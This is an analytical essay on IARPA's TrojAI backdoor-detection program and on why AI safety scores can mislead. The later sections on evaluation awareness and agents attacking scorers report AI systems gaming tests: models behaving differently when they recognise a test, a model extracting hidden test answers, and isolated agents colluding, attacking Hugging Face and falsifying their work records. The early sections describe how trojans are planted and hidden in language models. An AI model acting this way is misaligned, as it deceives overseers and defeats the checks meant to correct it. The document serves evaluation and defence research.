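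The evaluators were much less independent of IARPA than of the researchers. They worked for its program, and testing came out of its budget, although a notice on the Software Engineering Institute's chapters credits the Defense Department with funding that work. The evaluators also chose the trojans. NIST describes reviewing the difficulty after each round and adapting the next one, and under NIST's *License* its staff may use the submitted containers to help design later rounds. Adapting the difficulty is sensible because a test that everyone passes doesn't help anyone improve, but it makes scores from different rounds a poor record of progress. Detectors could improve while their scores fell because the evaluators had made the problem harder, or the reverse.

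The evaluators then helped write the final report with the performers and the IARPA manager who ran the program. The manager, Kristopher Reese, told SIGNAL Media that the performers and evaluators had together produced more than 150 publications, which he cited as evidence of the program's scientific impact. People who report on their own program have an incentive to conclude that it worked. The chapter on over-fitting twice describes its findings as signs of success, once for Perspecta's broader results and once because scores tended to improve before teams passed a round. An outside reviewer might have put more weight on the detectors that failed on the next round's models.

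Still, the evaluators published those failures and reported that detectors easily over-fit to the details of a round. NIST has released many of its models, so other researchers can repeat much of the work. IARPA could get more independence quite cheaply by paying an outsider to write the chapter on whether the program had succeeded.

A company that tests its own AI model has none of this separation. It chooses which tests to run and publish, knows the answers, and can retrain the model on whatever it got wrong. The company also has full access to the model and knows it better than anyone else, so its tests may find problems that an outsider would miss. But readers of a good result can't tell how many other tests the company ran or whether it trained the model to pass. TrojAI removed most of these doubts about the performers by having someone else hold the models and run the software. This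 didn't require the evaluators to be independent of the sponsor.

### Testing a closed model

TrojAI's evaluators had made the models themselves, so they could organise the tests as they liked. The developer of a closed model, however, keeps the weights private and lets others use the model only through its own servers. An evaluator would have to keep its questions secret from the developer, who would also want to protect the weights.

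In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's servers. But the developer can record the questions and train the model on them, so the evaluator can't count on any question staying secret after its first use. The evaluator also can't be sure that the model answering is the one customers will get. And it can't use most of TrojAI's methods, which examine a model's weights or work backwards through the model to reconstruct the trigger.

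The developer could instead give the evaluator a copy of the weights, if it trusted the evaluator's security. The evaluator would then need much more hardware than NIST had. NIST's later graphics processors had 40 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per weight, TrojAI's largest models, with 9 billion weights, take up 18 gigabytes and fit on one processor. A model with a trillion weights would need 50 processors just to hold its weights.

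Reversing NIST's arrangement would probably be more practical. The evaluator would put its test in a container, and the developer would run it next to the model on an isolated machine that released only an agreed set of scores. The evaluator would need its own staff on site, or some technical means, to check that the machine was isolated and that nobody had copied the questions. It would also need a digital fingerprint of the weights to confirm later that the developer had released the same model. The two sides would have to agree before the test on who could publish the results.

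Even with complete access, the evaluator would have to plant trojans in copies of the model to get an answer key. It would need the developer's permission to train those copies further, and the results might still be too optimistic. TrojAI's evaluators found that a trojan is much easier to detect in a model retrained from a known original, because a detector can look at what changed. If a trojan entered during the developer's own training, there would be no clean original to compare against. If the detector then found nothing in the developer's actual model, the evaluator could report how often the detector had missed trojans in the copies, but it wouldn't know whether the detector had also missed one in the actual model.

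## What the TrojAI program found and what its scores missed

TrojAI's teams tried many ways of finding trojans, and most of the successful detectors used one of two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. Trigger inversion runs the model to try to reconstruct the trigger. Each method produced nearly perfect scores in some rounds. Yet Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models have made traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Some of the best evidence that the scores overstated how well the detectors worked comes from experiments the evaluators ran outside the official rounds.

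### Searching the weights

A trojan has to leave some mark on a model's weights, since the weights determine what the model does. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego found one such mark in the last layer of image classifiers. That layer has a row of weights for each class, and the model picks the class whose row produces the highest score for the image. A trojaned model has to assign almost any image with the trigger to the attacker's target class, so that class's row ends up with unusually large positive weights.

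Suppose a five-class model has row sums of 9, 10, 10, 11 and 25. Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier, divides the gap between the suspicious value and its nearest neighbour by the range. Here that gives (25 − 11)/(25 − 9) = 0.875. With five values, a ratio above about 0.71 indicates an outlier at 95 percent confidence, so the detector flags the model. The test takes very little compute, but it only suits trojans that turn every class into the same target.

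Most weight-analysis detectors used many more statistics. A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) calculated the mean, spread and extremes of the weights in each layer, along with singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. The team then trained an ordinary classifier on labelled models to learn which statistics separated trojaned models from clean ones. In one malware round, this detector checked all the models in about ten minutes and achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.99.

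Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, moves the model's weights but doesn't change its behavior. This makes it harder to compare weights across models, so one detector sorted them by size first. On small image networks trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But on one group of TrojAI models it lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80, probably because models adapted from the same published original keep their neurons in the same order, and sorting discards that information. Whether sorting helps therefore depends on how the model was made, which a buyer may not know.

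With the dataset and trigger held fixed, ICSI's detector became less accurate as the models grew. A large network can learn a trojan through small changes to many weights, whereas a small one has to change some weights a lot. Detection is hardest when a large network does a simple task, because it has many weights it doesn't need. A larger model also yields more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled examples, which are scarcer because large models are expensive to build. ICSI warns that different architectures aren't strictly comparable, so size may not explain the whole decline.

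Even when weight analysis works, it gives the buyer only a probability that the model contains a trojan, without a trigger to show the seller or test on the model.

### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion can supply that evidence. It starts with the suspect model and, usually, a few clean inputs. For an image classifier, the detector chooses a possible target class, puts the same patch on every clean image, and repeatedly adjusts the patch to reduce

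(average error in producing the target class) + *λ* × (size of the patch),

where *λ* sets how strongly the search prefers small patches. The detector uses gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's output, to decide how to adjust the patch. A large enough patch will change almost any model's answer. If a small one sends nearly every image to the same class, the model probably has a trojan.

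The search is slow because the target class is unknown. K-Arm, a method from Purdue University, spent most of its time on the classes whose patches were shrinking fastest, and cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with two well-known methods. Scanning object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture, means searching far more possibilities. In one round, performers had ten minutes per model, but existing scanners took an average of 50 hours. Purdue's ODSCAN narrowed the search to the most likely pairs of classes and parts of the image, and finished in a few hundred seconds. In a later object-detection round, it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.926. ICSI's weight analysis reached 0.75, and the detector that could sort weights never scored above 0.56.

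Text is harder to search than images because a word can't change by a small amount. PICCOLO, another Purdue method, replaced the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities covering the whole vocabulary, which the search could adjust gradually. It then checked whether the model was unusually sensitive to any of the most likely words. Its ROC-AUC was around 0.9 in tests on 3,839 models. But the number of possible triggers grows very quickly with their length. BERT, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 30,522 words and word fragments, which can form about 28 trillion sequences of three.

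For large language models, the Purdue team mostly avoided this problem by looking for the trojan's output instead of its trigger. Suppose a trojan makes a chatbot reply, "Click this link for more information." Training the model on that exact reply makes each word a strong predictor of the next, even without the trigger. The team's detector, BAIT, tries each word in the vocabulary as the first word of the reply to a set of ordinary prompts, and checks whether the model continues with the same words with far higher probability than it should. BAIT averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, against 0.61 for the methods the team adapted for comparison. It got a perfect score in TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round, and did so again without any changes after the evaluators revised the round.

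This ingenious solution suited the round's design, in which every trojan had one fixed sequence of words as its trigger and another as its response. But attackers don't have to use fixed sequences. Some of TrojAI's own evaluators have planted trojans that made a model ignore its safety training when a request was about a certain topic, such as computer science. The model's harmful answers would then vary with the request, so BAIT would have no single sentence to recover. Attackers can also adapt to searches that use gradients. Researchers in the program developed GRASP, a way of training a trojan that hid it from those searches without making it less effective.

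### Trojans that don't always work

The April 2024 round also had a rule that made its trojans easier to find. A poisoned model qualified only if every trojan in it worked on more than 95 percent of triggered inputs. The model also had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam TrojAI used to measure general ability. The evaluators trained 209 models for the round but left some out of its official training and test sets.

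Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, one of the testing partners, later used the leftover models to test whether detectors could find less reliable trojans. An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a reliable trojan, and an unreliable one takes fewer poisoned training examples to plant, so the victim is less likely to notice.

The evaluators first tried this on the August 2023 question-answering round. To enter that round, a poisoned model had to score above 0.75 on both ordinary and triggered questions on F1, a measure of how closely its answers match the expected ones. For triggered questions, the expected answers were the attacker's. The evaluators now selected models that still scored above 0.75 on ordinary questions but scored below 0.75 on triggered ones. Most of these models scored between about 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered questions, and none scored above 0.6. The evaluators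 then ran every detector that teams had submitted up to March 2024 and compared its results on these weaker trojans with its original score.

The median ROC-AUC across all submissions fell by less than 0.05. The evaluators checked whether the drop was small only because some detectors were already close to guessing, so their scores had little room to fall. They found no strong relationship between a detector's original score and the size of its drop, which suggests that the detectors in this round were probably detecting something that weak and strong trojans have in common.

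The April 2024 round went differently. From 40 leftover models, the evaluators selected 12 that still did well enough on MMLU but in which no trojan met the 95 percent standard. They tested each team's best detector as of 1 July 2024 on these 12. Four of the detectors had a ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the official test set, but their results on the weaker trojans varied widely, and the worst did about as well as random guessing.

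The four detectors were not equally good and the problem was not solved, although the leaderboard made it look otherwise. The evaluators had a sensible reason for the 95 percent rule: if a trojan rarely works, it is unclear whether the model should count as poisoned. But the rule also meant that every poisoned model had learned its trojan thoroughly, so a detector could do well by looking for signs of thorough learning. BAIT, for example, looks for a sequence that the model completes with great confidence, and a half-learned response might not reach its threshold.

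Twelve models are too few to establish how much worse the detectors are. If the evaluators compared the 12 with six clean models, for example, a detector that guessed would typically score about 0.15 above or below 0.5. The detector that scored close to chance might therefore be moderately useful on a larger sample. The 12 models also came from one family of trojans, and the question-answering results show that weak trojans don't always defeat detectors. The experiment does establish that the perfect scores held only for the trojans that the rule allowed.

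The experiment also took little extra work, because NIST had already built the models that exposed the weakness and had set them aside for not meeting the standard. A future program could keep such models and report separate scores for trojans that work, say, 20, 50 and 95 percent of the time.

### How the evaluators planted the trojan

Another experiment on models from the same round had a similar result. Some of the evaluators tested whether a linear probe, about the simplest detector possible, could detect an active trojan from inside a language model. As a model processes text, it represents the text as a long list of numbers after each layer. The evaluators averaged these lists over inputs that set off the trojan and over inputs that didn't, then subtracted the second average from the first. The further a new input's numbers lie in the direction of this difference, the more likely the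 trojan is active.

The researchers trained probes for every trojan in 40 of the round's 209 models. They worried that a probe might only be recognising the last word of the trigger, so in one version they also put that word into the clean inputs. This made little difference to the best results. The probes had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 at the best layer for each trojan, and most stopped improving after the fourth of 32 layers.

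The mean combined two groups with very different results. In some training examples, the evaluators put the trojan's response immediately after the trigger, and in others they put it at a random point later in the text. The mean ROC-AUC was 0.998 for the first group and 0.865 for the second. Placement mattered far more than anything else the evaluators examined, including trigger length and the amount of poisoned data. If they had always put the response immediately after the trigger, they would have concluded that probes are almost infallible.

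A buyer couldn't use these probes to decide whether an unfamiliar model has a trojan. Training a probe requires examples that set off the trojan, so the buyer would already have to know the trigger. Once the trigger is known, a probe could help block triggered inputs while the model is in use.

### Faults that nobody planted

TrojAI's detectors also flagged some clean models as trojaned. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had flagged. In most of the first 12 rounds, these made up between 4 and 14 percent of the clean models (36 out of 252 in the fifth round). Several teams using different methods are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, so APL suspected that these models had "natural trojans", accidental weaknesses that behave like planted ones. For example, a model trained mostly on images of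 cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow, and someone who discovers this can exploit it.

APL looked for accidental weaknesses in traffic-sign classifiers by designing patches to fool both clean and poisoned models. Some of the patches it found in poisoned models closely resembled the planted triggers, and it set aside every patch that involved the same classes as a planted trigger. Among the rest, no patch of the size and position used for the round's triggers worked more than 80 percent of the time, and clean and poisoned models were about equally vulnerable. The planted triggers worked almost every time. The accidental weaknesses were therefore real but less reliable than the planted triggers, at least in this round.

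The evidence on what causes the false alarms is less consistent. The evaluators used adversarial training partly to prevent accidental weaknesses, and Purdue researchers found that natural triggers were common in models trained without it. But APL found that the clean models many detectors wrongly flagged tended to have received more adversarial training than other clean models. Both findings could be right if the training removes some weaknesses but also makes clean models look more unusual to a detector. APL's pattern didn't appear in every round, though, and it doesn't establish that adversarial training caused the false alarms.

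Purdue's Ex-Ray partly solves this problem. When a detector finds a possible trigger that turns one class into another, Ex-Ray checks whether the trigger affects the same neurons that normally distinguish the two classes. If it does, the trigger is probably an ordinary feature of the target class. This check raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41 percent. But even when a scanner correctly reports that a buyer's model is clean, the model may have an accidental weakness that an attacker could exploit.

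### New kinds of models

Detectors that did well on one kind of model often failed on another. The detector that could sort weights had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on an image-classification round and 1.00 on a round of game-playing models, but it was close to guessing on object detectors. ICSI's detector scored 0.99 in two malware rounds and 0.72 in a third. One exception was SRI International's detector for models that navigate a simple game world, which scored 0.99 on the original game and 0.98 on a randomised version without any adjustment. But the two games were closely related, and Reese and colleagues say that moving to a new domain took the teams a lot of work.

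A separate analysis found that many detectors were robust to changes in a model's architecture but extremely sensitive to how long it was trained and the size of its training steps. A seller might not disclose those settings, and even a buyer who had them might not know which detector to use.

One method trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then measured how far their weights differed from the suspect's. In this way it tried to avoid comparing the suspect with a library of labelled models. Poisoned models showed discrepancies, presumably because the students had learned the ordinary task without the trojan. The evaluators count this among the most successful methods when data is scarce, as it is for most buyers.

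The evaluators also found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team. This supports IARPA's practice of paying several teams to try different approaches to the same problem, since combining detectors that make different mistakes can reduce errors. But the mixed results on the holdout set weaken the case for this practice.

### Repairing a model without knowing the trigger

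The program made less progress on removing trojans. Peraton Labs and Indiana University developed a repair method called Selective Amnesia, which retrains the model on clean examples with random labels until it forgets both its ordinary task and the trojan. The method then retrains the model on a small set of correctly labelled examples, which restores the ordinary task but should not restore the trojan, because none of the examples contains the trigger.

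SRI's method for image classifiers corrected the model's internal signals as it processed each image, without changing the weights. It compared those signals with the ones produced by 300 reference images. Afterwards, the trojans worked on 7 percent of triggered images, and the poisoned models classified 96 percent of normal images correctly. When suspicious weights were deleted instead, the trojans worked on 24 percent of triggered images, and accuracy was 71 percent. But SRI had trained its method on 288 similar classifiers, half of them trojaned, and the method was less effective when the reference images came from a different source.

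Results for language models were much worse than their scores suggest. The basic formula for Fidelity, the program's repair score, is undefined for a clean model. In their chapter on repair, Reese and colleagues explain that a clean model's score is instead the share of its ability that the repair preserved. The overall score therefore falls when a repair damages clean models, but a repair that leaves them unchanged gets full credit for them. The leaderboard averages imply that 12 of the 21 test models were poisoned and nine were clean, so a repair that did nothing would score 9/21, or about 0.43.

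The best entry scored 0.520, but after its repairs the trojans still worked on an average of 66 percent of triggered inputs. An entry labelled as an example scored 0.455 and left the trojans working 76 percent of the time. Doing nothing would have scored 0.43, so the best repair was only a modest improvement. A separate score for poisoned models would have made this obvious.

Even after a much better repair, a buyer couldn't confirm that a trojan was gone. The evaluators can measure this because they know the trigger, but a buyer who doesn't know it can only observe that the model behaves normally, as it did before the repair. Reese and colleagues therefore call complete removal an unsolved problem and want research into methods with a mathematical guarantee. Some existing methods offer limited guarantees by adding random noise during training, but that doesn't help someone who has bought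 a finished model.

### What the program left behind

TrojAI's most durable product is probably its collection of models with known trojans, which other researchers can use to test methods that didn't exist when the program began. Several teams also published their code. The public leaderboard was less successful. In 2024, IARPA was still inviting outside researchers to submit detectors, and Reese and colleagues admit that they had hoped for more involvement from the research community. Outsiders had to package their detectors for NIST's servers and got no program money to pay for the work, which may have put people off.

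The collection is also weakest in the areas where the need has grown most. Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas the program covered only partly or not at all, although a few of its models had nine billion. Reese and colleagues, who worked on the program, say it met its core objectives but feels as if it is ending too soon. They expect other DARPA and IARPA programs to continue the work.

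IARPA also had a companion program, SAILS, on attacks that extract training data from a model. An evaluator can create an answer key for that problem too, by recording which data went into each model. The choice of test cases would matter just as much, because some training data is easier to extract than the rest. TrojAI's results can't show whether SAILS dealt with this well. A fair comparison would need SAILS's scores against attacks its performers had not seen.

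IFP, a Washington think tank, says TrojAI addressed "exactly the right problem, but at too small a scale", and criticises it for not working closely with the companies that build the most advanced models. IFP was arguing for a new government office with a $250 million pilot, so it had a reason to find the existing effort inadequate. If TrojAI cost about $10 million a year, as Matheny's figures suggest for a typical unclassified program, the pilot's budget would fund it for 25 years. TrojAI's teams found several ways to detect simple trojans in fairly small models, so IFP goes too far when it says there are no known strategies for detecting this kind of attack.

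The criticism about the companies is harder to answer. IFP wants teams of mock attackers to test how leading developers select their data and train their models. If a developer let such a team plant a trojan while training an experimental model, evaluators would have a known trojan in a model made the way commercial ones are. TrojAI's language models didn't meet that condition, because the evaluators planted every trojan by retraining a model someone else had already trained.

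## Why a good score may not show a safe system

TrojAI's scores overstated how well its detectors worked, even though the models being inspected couldn't react to the test. Those models were finished files on NIST's machine, and only the detectors were scored. A broader program on AI safety would often score the AI system itself, which can do well on a safety test because it is lucky, is capable, or recognises the test.

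### The winner's score is too high

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits it into four mechanisms. The one called "regressional" requires only that a score contain some error, so it can occur even when nobody cheats.

Suppose a system's score *M* is its true safety *G* plus an error *E*. *G* and *E* are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1. One system scores 2. Its score is the sum of two quantities that behave identically, so on average each contributed half, and the system's expected safety is 1. In general,

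expected *G* = *M* × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(*E*)).

About 8 percent of the systems that score 2 are less safe than the average system.

Every score shrinks by the same fraction, so the ranking stays the same. Tournament organizers can ignore the problem if they only have to decide which team to keep, but a customer who needs to know how safe the winner is can't ignore it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since Bayes' theorem gives the right discount. But the evaluator has to know how large the errors are to calculate that discount.

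A new test is often more practical. If its errors are independent of the old test's, the system that scored 2 will average 1 on the new test, and the funder can publish that score instead. Apart from preventing cheating, this is the best argument for TrojAI's holdout sets. Using several tests also helps. If their errors are independent and equally large, a high scorer's expected safety rises from half its score with one test to *k*/(*k* + 1) of its average score with *k* tests, or four fifths with four. But errors that the tests share don't cancel out, so four tests built from the same artificial prompts may be little better than one.

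Normally distributed errors are rarely very large, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors follow this distribution. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the true goal, a higher score among the top scorers goes with a worse result on the goal. In a safety test, a loophole that earns full marks would be an error of this kind. Systems that exploited it would gather at the top of the leaderboard, and a funder might do better with a system that scored well but not at the top.

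In Manheim and Garrabrant's other three variants, the link between score and goal breaks. "Extremal" failure happens when selection pushes a system outside the range in which the link held. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A safety test that worked on chatbots could fail in the same way on agents, AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. In "causal" failure, someone raises the score in a way that bypasses the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of an automatic grader that learns to prefer long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting answers with that grader then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

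The "adversarial" variant involves other people or systems with their own goals. The usual example is colonial India, where the British supposedly paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A funder that pays by score creates the same incentive. TrojAI's teams responded mildly to this incentive by clipping their detectors' probabilities, which could turn a fail into a pass without changing any of the detectors' verdicts. Hidden tests block the crudest responses, such as memorising the answers, but they don't stop a team from learning what the scoring rule rewards.

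### Safety scores that follow capability

A more capable model usually does better on most tests, including many that its makers call safety tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this tendency in 26 chat models. They applied principal component analysis to a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, to find the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark arranged so that higher meant safer.

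| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
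| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. This makes the safety benchmarks look slightly worse than they are, because a combined score contains less noise than a single test and so correlates more strongly with everything. Still, a benchmark with a correlation above 0.8 can measure little that is separate from capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability, and that developers could therefore present ordinary capability improvements as progress on safety. They call this "safetywashing", a term they also apply to researchers who describe capability work as safety work to please grantmakers.

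A property that correlates strongly with capability can still be important. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users, whatever the reason. But if models will become more truthful as companies make them more capable, public money spent on truthfulness may pay for something that would have happened anyway. This argument is a good default, but it assumes that the correlation will hold for models much stronger than those tested, and that assumption fails in the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

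A low correlation with capability isn't a merit in itself either, as Ren and colleagues recognise. A benchmark that marked at random would have a correlation of zero. The biosecurity result also shows that capability can dominate a score by lowering it, so a developer could get an excellent mark by building a model that knows very little.

Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. An IARPA program can go further, because its evaluators can give every performer the same model and score only what the performer's method adds. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will do this voluntarily, since it is tempting to raise a score on a popular benchmark by using a better model, but a test and evaluation team can enforce it. In TrojAI, every detector in a round examined the same models, so no team could gain by supplying a more capable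 one.

The numbers in their study are now mostly of historical interest because its strongest models date from early 2024, and later work has complicated the picture. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether models choose to use dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general quality. This fits a pattern that Ren and colleagues tentatively suggested, in which scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics correlate with capability, but scores on tests of how it behaves often don't.

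Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that the choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of test. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents. One of these, R-Judge, shows a model the records of 571 agent runs and asks which were unsafe. Its headline metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe runs that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches them all, and its warnings are right 52.7 percent of the time, because that is the share of unsafe runs. Its F1 is therefore

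2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69,

which beats five of the 21 real models with valid results. F1 also had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' scores on MMLU, the academic exam. The share of safe runs that a model correctly called safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. A funder could report that agent safety follows capability or that it doesn't, using the same answers from the same models.

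Wang and colleagues also found that three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models quite differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best safety score on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks and measures how much of each task they complete. But on R-Judge it recognised only 4 percent of safe runs as safe. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses from one that tries and fails, so some of the small model's apparent safety may have been incompetence, which would disappear when the developer releases a better model.

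This disagreement supports using several measures and publishing them separately. That makes it harder to win by exploiting one metric, and it shows when a system is safe in one respect and dangerous in another. But when there are several measures, patterns can appear among them by chance. Wang and colleagues thought they had found a trade-off between two of the benchmarks after seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 after 18 models. A safety program with only a few performers would often have too few systems to tell a real pattern from a chance one.

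### Systems that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it will pass any test it recognises. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, and the developer OpenAI encountered this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from its user. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they were aware of being tested and more if they were not. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models getting better at recognising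 tests.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the records of 413 test conversations and 333 apparently real ones, and asked which were which. The models' ROC-AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best within each of the three companies' model families. Two of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that relies on such tests.

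These figures measure an ability that a model may have without using. Li and colleagues regard them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly, which nobody has checked. The measurement also has errors. Every judge rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. Differences between the models that wrote the conversations accounted for 11 percent of the variation in the judges' scores, enough to change which judge appeared most aware.

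Researchers also disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found in the same year that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. This doesn't directly contradict Apollo and OpenAI, since the effect may vary with the model and the temptation, and a model can recognise a test without saying so. But it does mean that counting how often models say they are being tested is a poor way to decide which results to trust.

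A model can distort a test result without recognising every test. Suppose it misbehaves in 5 percent of the cases it takes for real use and never in those it takes for tests. If it recognises 80 percent of the tests, the evaluator will observe misbehaviour in 1 percent of them (0.2 × 5 percent). If it recognises 99 percent, the evaluator will observe misbehaviour in 0.05 percent, or one test in 2,000. That is a hundredth of the real rate, and the difference comes entirely from recognition. Evaluators could correct for this if they knew the recognition rate, but they would have to infer it from the same model.

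*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case, disclosed by the developer Anthropic, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. A funder should want its evaluators to be free to do this, but a program with a fixed pass mark and a deadline would pressure them to produce a score anyway.

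Evaluators can try to make tests more realistic, but newer models are also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use. Evaluators with access to a model's internals can also try adjusting its internal signals during a test. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently during tests, then used this method to make it behave in a test as it did with real users. Because they had created the difference themselves, they knew what behaviour to expect if the method worked. The method is much harder to check on a model whose real behaviour is unknown, and outside evaluators usually don't have the access it requires.

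### Systems that attack the scorer

An AI agent that can run code can also interfere with the test. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, encountered this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In some cases the model extracted information about hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the task.

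METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the longest tasks then had no data. METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust.

A customer who wants software written to specification should count the cheating as failure, but someone who wants to know how much damage the model could do has reason to count at least some of it as success, because finding an unexpected way around a restriction is a dangerous skill. METR relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on long-term trends to judge that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post, although METR says the review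 didn't change its conclusions.

METR also found the visible cheating reassuring in one way, since it suggested that OpenAI would have noticed worse behaviour as well. If a later model cheated much less, METR might be more worried, because the model could have learned to hide its cheating. A funder that ranks systems on a leaderboard therefore could not tell from a falling rate of detected misconduct alone whether models were misbehaving less or hiding it more effectively.

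Less than two weeks after METR published these results, an OpenAI test got out of control. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of software-hacking tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

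The agents believed that the scorer would read the records of their work to check that they had solved each task in the intended way. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check. Agents looked for ways to falsify their records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records it evaluated. This figure is approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact their report. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

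This incident undermines an assumption behind TrojAI's security. If NIST's isolated machine had leaked, the program would have lost a dataset. When the software under test is a capable agent, isolation also protects people outside the test, so the evaluator can't treat it as routine administration. The evaluator also can't fully trust a record that the agent was able to alter.

The test contributed to the problem. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks, which an honest agent could only fail. The benchmark's developers hadn't realised that the flaws in these tasks couldn't be exploited. A few wrong labels in TrojAI made a detector's score slightly worse, but a faulty task in a test of agents can reward the behaviour that a safety program is trying to prevent. Evaluators should therefore first confirm that each task can be passed honestly. They could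 also include a few tasks known to be impossible and give agents credit for saying so.

### Failures too rare to find by sampling

Even an honest test of a system that isn't trying to pass can miss rare failures. If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, evaluators can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with that confidence therefore takes about three million trials without a failure.

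To be likely to pass, a system must fail much less often than the requirement allows. A system that fails once per million uses has a 5 percent chance of completing three million trials without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance, it would have to fail less than about once in 28 million uses. If the evaluators allow one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so they need 4.7 million trials to make the same claim. A service that handles ten million requests a day could meet the requirement and still fail ten times a day.

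Repeated attempts make a clean result less convincing. Suppose a system fails once in a thousand uses, and the evaluator requires 3,000 trials without a failure. The system will pass about 5 percent of the time. If its developer submits 14 versions that are no better than the original, the chance that at least one will pass is slightly better than even. The developer may sincerely believe that the last change fixed the problem. This is regressional Goodhart again and, as before, the evaluator should retest the passing version on new cases before accepting the result.

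The trials must also be independent. An evaluator might produce 3,000 prompts by changing the names and places in 100 basic scenarios. If a model handles every version of a scenario in the same way, the evaluator has only 100 independent trials and can rule out only a failure rate above 3 percent. In the Hugging Face incident, agents in supposedly separate runs shared information and worked together, so no calculation that treated their runs as separate trials could have estimated the risk.

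The sampling assumption fails when an attacker chooses the input. If the attacker has planted a trojan, tests on millions of ordinary inputs without the trigger provide almost no evidence about what the trigger would do. A detector may not help if the trojan is as unreliable as some that TrojAI's detectors missed. Evaluators can count attackers who fail instead of inputs, but hiring attackers is expensive. If 30 independent teams of equal skill all fail to break a system, then by the rule of three the next such team could still have up to about a 10 percent chance of succeeding.

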